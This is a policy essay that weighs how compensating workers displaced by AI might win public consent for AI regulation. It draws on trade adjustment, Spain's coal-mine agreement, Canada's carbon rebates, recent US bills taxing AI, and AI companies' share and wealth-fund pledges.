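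Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) comes closer to a test. Margalit found that voters punished the president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost for other reasons. But between 2000 and 2004, this punishment was milder in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Even a small programme may therefore have made voters more tolerant where it reached people. But these areas may also have differed in other ways, such as having active unions that knew how to apply.

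### Coal mines and carbon rebates

The most encouraging precedent comes from Spain. In October 2018 the Socialist government, the unions and the mining companies agreed on terms for closing most of the country's remaining coal mines by the end of the year. The €250 million agreement let miners aged 48 and over retire early, and offered younger ones retraining and work restoring the land. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2024) compared how the Socialist vote share changed in mining municipalities and in similar municipalities without mines. At the next national election, in April 2019, the change was just under two percentage points better for the party in the mining municipalities.

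A government that closes mines would normally expect to lose votes there, so even a small gain is surprising. Bolet and her co-authors partly credit the unions, whose presence in the negotiations made the promises easier to believe. But European Union subsidy rules were about to force many of these mines to close anyway, so voters may have been comparing the agreement with closure on worse terms. The election also came only six months after the signing, too soon to know how well the government would keep its promises.

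Canada's experience is less encouraging. Its federal carbon tax on fuel began in 2019 and returned most of the revenue to households as rebates. Most households received more in rebates than they paid directly in tax. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed Canadians repeatedly before and after the tax began, as well as people in Switzerland, which has a similar rebate. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes* (2022) reports that many people did not know about the rebates and that people greatly underestimated their size. Telling Canadians the correct amount did not increase support for the tax, and may have reduced it among Conservative voters. In 2025 a new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer tax after years of Conservative campaigning against it.

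The Spanish agreement compensated people who knew exactly what they were losing and had negotiated the terms, whereas the Canadian rebate went to almost everyone and won little support. This is a problem for AI policy because the people AI harms are hard to identify, which is an argument for a broad payment like Canada's.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Trade Adjustment Assistance covered workers only after the government certified that foreign competition had contributed to their job losses. Officials running a similar programme for AI would have to decide whether AI had caused a particular person's job loss, but economists have not settled whether it has caused job losses even among young workers as a whole.

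The comparison is weakest for young people whom firms never hired. They have no former employer to name on an application and no previous wage on which to base wage insurance. Unemployment insurance requires a record of recent earnings, which most new graduates lack. Leicht told ChinaTalk that financial compensation works reasonably well for a 55-year-old steelworker, who can stop working ten years early, but that nothing similar exists when entry-level jobs disappear. A payment can replace a year's income for a 23-year-old, but not the experience that would have led to a better job.

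The number of people to compensate also differs. The Spanish closures eliminated slightly more than a thousand jobs, so the agreement was worth roughly €250,000 per job, although some of the money went to the wider region. If American unemployment rose by one percentage point, or 1.7 million people, compensating them at $250,000 each would cost $425 billion.

Spain's coal agreement compensated people who lost from the government's own climate policy, which helped them accept that policy. But an accountant replaced by AI loses nothing from a law that requires audits of frontier models, so compensating her removes no reason to oppose the law. The coal agreement is a much better guide to a long pause in AI development, which would put electricians and other data-centre builders out of work. Like the miners, those workers would have employers and unions, and they could blame a government decision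 for their losses. For audit laws, compensation can help only indirectly, by making voters less likely to vote out the government that passed them.

### Cash, computing power and help with finding work

Politicians in most parliaments rarely propose compensation for AI's effects on work, but several members of Congress now have. In *Politics without Policy*, written before most of these bills, Leicht argued that none of the available ideas was politically viable. His test was whether a mainstream politician would feel good about introducing the idea as a bill tomorrow. Politicians have since introduced several such bills, but the bills still lack the votes to pass.

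Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, would reach young people whom firms never hired, without anyone having to establish why they weren't hired. But paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of the country's output. Leicht notes that a majority of Americans opposed the idea in 2020, and he expects support to fall further once opponents persuade people that they would pay in more than they got back. He also thinks a basic income does little for people's sense of purpose or their political standing.

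Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested instead giving people a share of computing power, which they could sell or use to run AI systems for their own benefit. In principle, this would give them something productive to own. Leicht objects that no large group of voters currently wants computing power, whereas everyone knows what to do with money. He suggests that a policy could let people choose between the two, though most would presumably take the cash.

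Wage insurance is cheaper because it goes only to people who have lost a job and found a worse-paid one. Anthropic (2026) lists it among the measures worth adopting now, citing American evidence that it gets people back to work and pays for itself by raising tax revenue and reducing spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American evidence comes from a part of Trade Adjustment Assistance that was open only to workers aged 50 and over, so it doesn't cover younger workers.

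Hiring subsidies are the one proposal designed for people starting their careers. Firms train junior staff partly as an investment, and each firm can save money by letting others do the training. If all firms do this, the economy runs short of experienced workers a few years later. Leicht told ChinaTalk that a subsidy is "tentatively the least bad" remedy. He would also reduce the tax advantage of software over people. An American employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, or $4,590 for a graduate earning $60,000, but no similar tax on $60,000 of AI use.

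Most of a hiring subsidy pays for hires that firms would have made anyway. If the government waived that $4,590 for every new graduate and firms hired 105 graduates instead of 100, the waiver would cost about $482,000, or $96,000 for each of the five extra jobs, which is well above the salary. The subsidy may also keep people in work that is about to disappear. Leicht accepts this risk because a subsidy could grow into a job guarantee if far more people needed one.

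Anthropic proposes to help new entrants too. For an economy with about 5% unemployment, it suggests investment accounts for children and young adults starting work, but says these would not cushion near-term job losses. It proposes monthly payments to entrants who have searched for work without success only once unemployment reaches around 10%. Young people would therefore wait longest for cash, although they are the group with the most evidence of harm.

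The same problem affects the newest bill in the Senate. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) explains that the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers, and let benefits last 52 weeks instead of 26 once unemployment reached 8.5%. American unemployment has been that high in only four periods since 1945. The economists who forecast 6% unemployment under rapid AI progress would not expect the longer benefits to begin. Even if they did, they would go only to people who had held jobs.

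### Who would pay

Four other proposals would make AI companies pay. The table draws on CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), iXBT's *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), and Roll Call (2026). Tokens are the small units of text that language models process, and developers usually charge by the token.

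| Sponsor | What companies would pay | What the money would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly | 5% of digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage, and 50% of excess profits | Retraining and other support for workers |
| Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs | A tax on tokens that rises with unemployment | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
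| Senator Ruben Gallego | 10% of data-centre revenue, a robot tax and possibly a token tax | A federal public works programme |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Half of the stock of AI companies with sales above $200 million, once | Payments to everyone, and later housing, health care and education |

Leicht prefers a higher corporate income tax to any tax on AI use. Suppose two accounting firms have 100 employees each. One keeps all of them and spends $2 million on AI to help them, while the other dismisses 50 and spends $1 million. A 10% token tax would cost the first firm $200,000, twice as much as the second, even though the first dismissed nobody. A tax on profits would take more from the second firm if the dismissals made it more profitable. It would also raise money wherever the gains from AI ended up.

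But a profits tax collects nothing from a developer that has yet to make a profit, and multinational companies are good at moving profits to low-tax countries. It is also a weaker political message. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, including the heads of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and several of these supporters stress that the AI industry would pay. Raising corporate tax would bring opposition from every other industry. If the purpose is to win consent, voters may need to see AI companies paying, even through a less efficient tax. Kelly's tax on excess profits is perhaps the best compromise, since it falls on gains and has a visible target.

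OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested taxing AI's gains. According to City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'*, OpenAI wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital, with incentives for firms that keep and retrain their staff. It also proposes a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's paper does not specify how to finance the fund, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possible sources of revenue if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, but says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that situation.

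Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would be far larger than anything the companies offer. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. For a graduate who missed out on a $60,000 job, that would replace less than 2% of the lost salary. The payments would also shrink if AI shares fell, which could well happen in the same recession that cost people their jobs.

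A windfall commitment is a company's promise to share part of its profits only if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) sets out an illustrative schedule under which a company would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded 0.1% of world output (about $120 billion today). A company that made $200 billion in profit would owe 1% of the $80 billion above that threshold, or $800 million. Companies can easily make this promise because most will never have to pay, but for the same reason it does little for someone who loses a job next year.

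### Would compensation remove the pressure to regulate?

Margalit's results suggest that help for displaced workers reduces their anger at the government. If so, it may also reduce their demand for new rules, which would give AI companies a selfish reason to support such help. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation.

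Compensating people who lose work to AI may reduce the pressure they put on governments to regulate it. That pressure was never likely to produce much frontier safety regulation, since people who lose work mostly want other things. Losing it would matter more for a long pause, which probably could not pass without angry workers.

The effect of compensation on feasibility also depends on how it changes both a law's chance of passing and its chance of surviving afterward. Suppose an audit law has a 60% chance of passing and, once passed, a 50% chance of surviving the next government, which gives it a 30% chance overall. If compensation raised the chance of survival to 80%, the overall chance would rise as long as the chance of passing stayed above 37.5%. Passing the audit law before the compensation would avoid most of this tradeoff. However, no study has measured either effect for AI, and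 the evidence from trade and coal concerns votes for a government rather than the survival of a particular law.

History also suggests that compensation does not always quiet a movement. Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in Germany in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from the Social Democrats, whose organisations he had banned. Workers took the insurance but kept demanding more, and the party's share of the vote rose from about 6% in 1881 to nearly 20% in 1890.

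### Promises that a later government can break

Under the consent argument, people accept disruption now in return for help that may come years later. By then they may have lost much of their leverage, and the government that made the promise may be out of office. Leicht raises this problem about basic income, which a government could stop paying. In *Uncertain Futures* (2023), Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley describe similar doubts in American fossil-fuel communities, where people questioned whether politicians would keep paying for a move to clean energy.

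People who lose from AI have reason to doubt that promised compensation will last. Congress let authorisation for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022, after which the Labor Department could not certify new groups of workers. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut that year's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because the state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend.

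Companies' promises are even easier to break. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that would be $100 billion, or about $290 for each American. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the plan needs stockholders' approval, that the board would decide whether to add more shares, and that Anthropic would own the fund outright. Anthropic has not said who would be eligible for payments or when. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government between 1% and 5% of its shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Once the government had the shares, OpenAI could not take them back, although a later Congress could still spend the proceeds on something else.

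The best protection is to pay people before asking them for anything in return. Money in a person's own investment account is hard for a later government to take back, and Anthropic favours starting such accounts early because they need time to grow. But an account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7% a year holds only about $1,400 after five years.

Automatic triggers can protect larger promises of compensation. Free Systems proposes a policy that would commit AI companies to share profits and compensate workers only if unemployment reaches a set level. Congress could still repeal it, but the payments would start without a new vote, and opponents would have to win one to stop them. That is a considerable advantage in a system where legislation can be blocked at so many points. Anthropic notes that the automatic extension of unemployment benefits that Congress created in 1970 can begin late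 and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. A trigger based on unemployment would also miss people who are underemployed, such as graduates working in cafés.

All these devices bind only one side of the bargain, because voters cannot promise to keep supporting audits after the money arrives. Most Canadians who gained overall from the carbon tax and rebate did nothing to save the tax. Compensation can make a backlash less likely, but it cannot guarantee that a rule will survive.

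### Settlements that the public did not win

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its proposals as "early and exploratory" and invites others to challenge them. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June. Free Systems argues that such offers cannot settle anything, however sincere they are, because the companies that profit from the disruption are proposing terms to people who have not yet organised or decided what they want. The article cites work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on how lasting institutions come from bargaining between groups that each have real power. It predicts that once large job losses arrive, workers will reject a shorter working week and a wealth fund as too little, and will demand bans on AI in particular industries and much higher taxes.

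Bismarck's insurance is a partial counterexample. Workers did not write those laws, and the Social Democrats voted against them, yet the system still forms the basis of German social insurance. A programme the public did not win can still last if people come to rely on it. But Bismarck was responding to an organised workers' party, and his laws did not end the conflict. AI companies that hope their offers will spare them tougher demands later therefore have reason to worry.

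Companies' proposals could become a real agreement if someone else negotiated the terms. The Spanish miners had unions that could refuse to sign, and Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a trust fund set up in federal law, which no company could withdraw. Such bills have little chance of passing while Trump is president. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, relaying a New York Times report, says that Republicans largely follow his hands-off approach. A bipartisan bill by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley has stalled even though it would only require employers to report AI-related layoffs.

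Unions also mainly represent people who have jobs. Nobody represents the graduates whom firms never hired, so Congress, the unions and the AI companies could all be satisfied with a deal that gave those graduates nothing.
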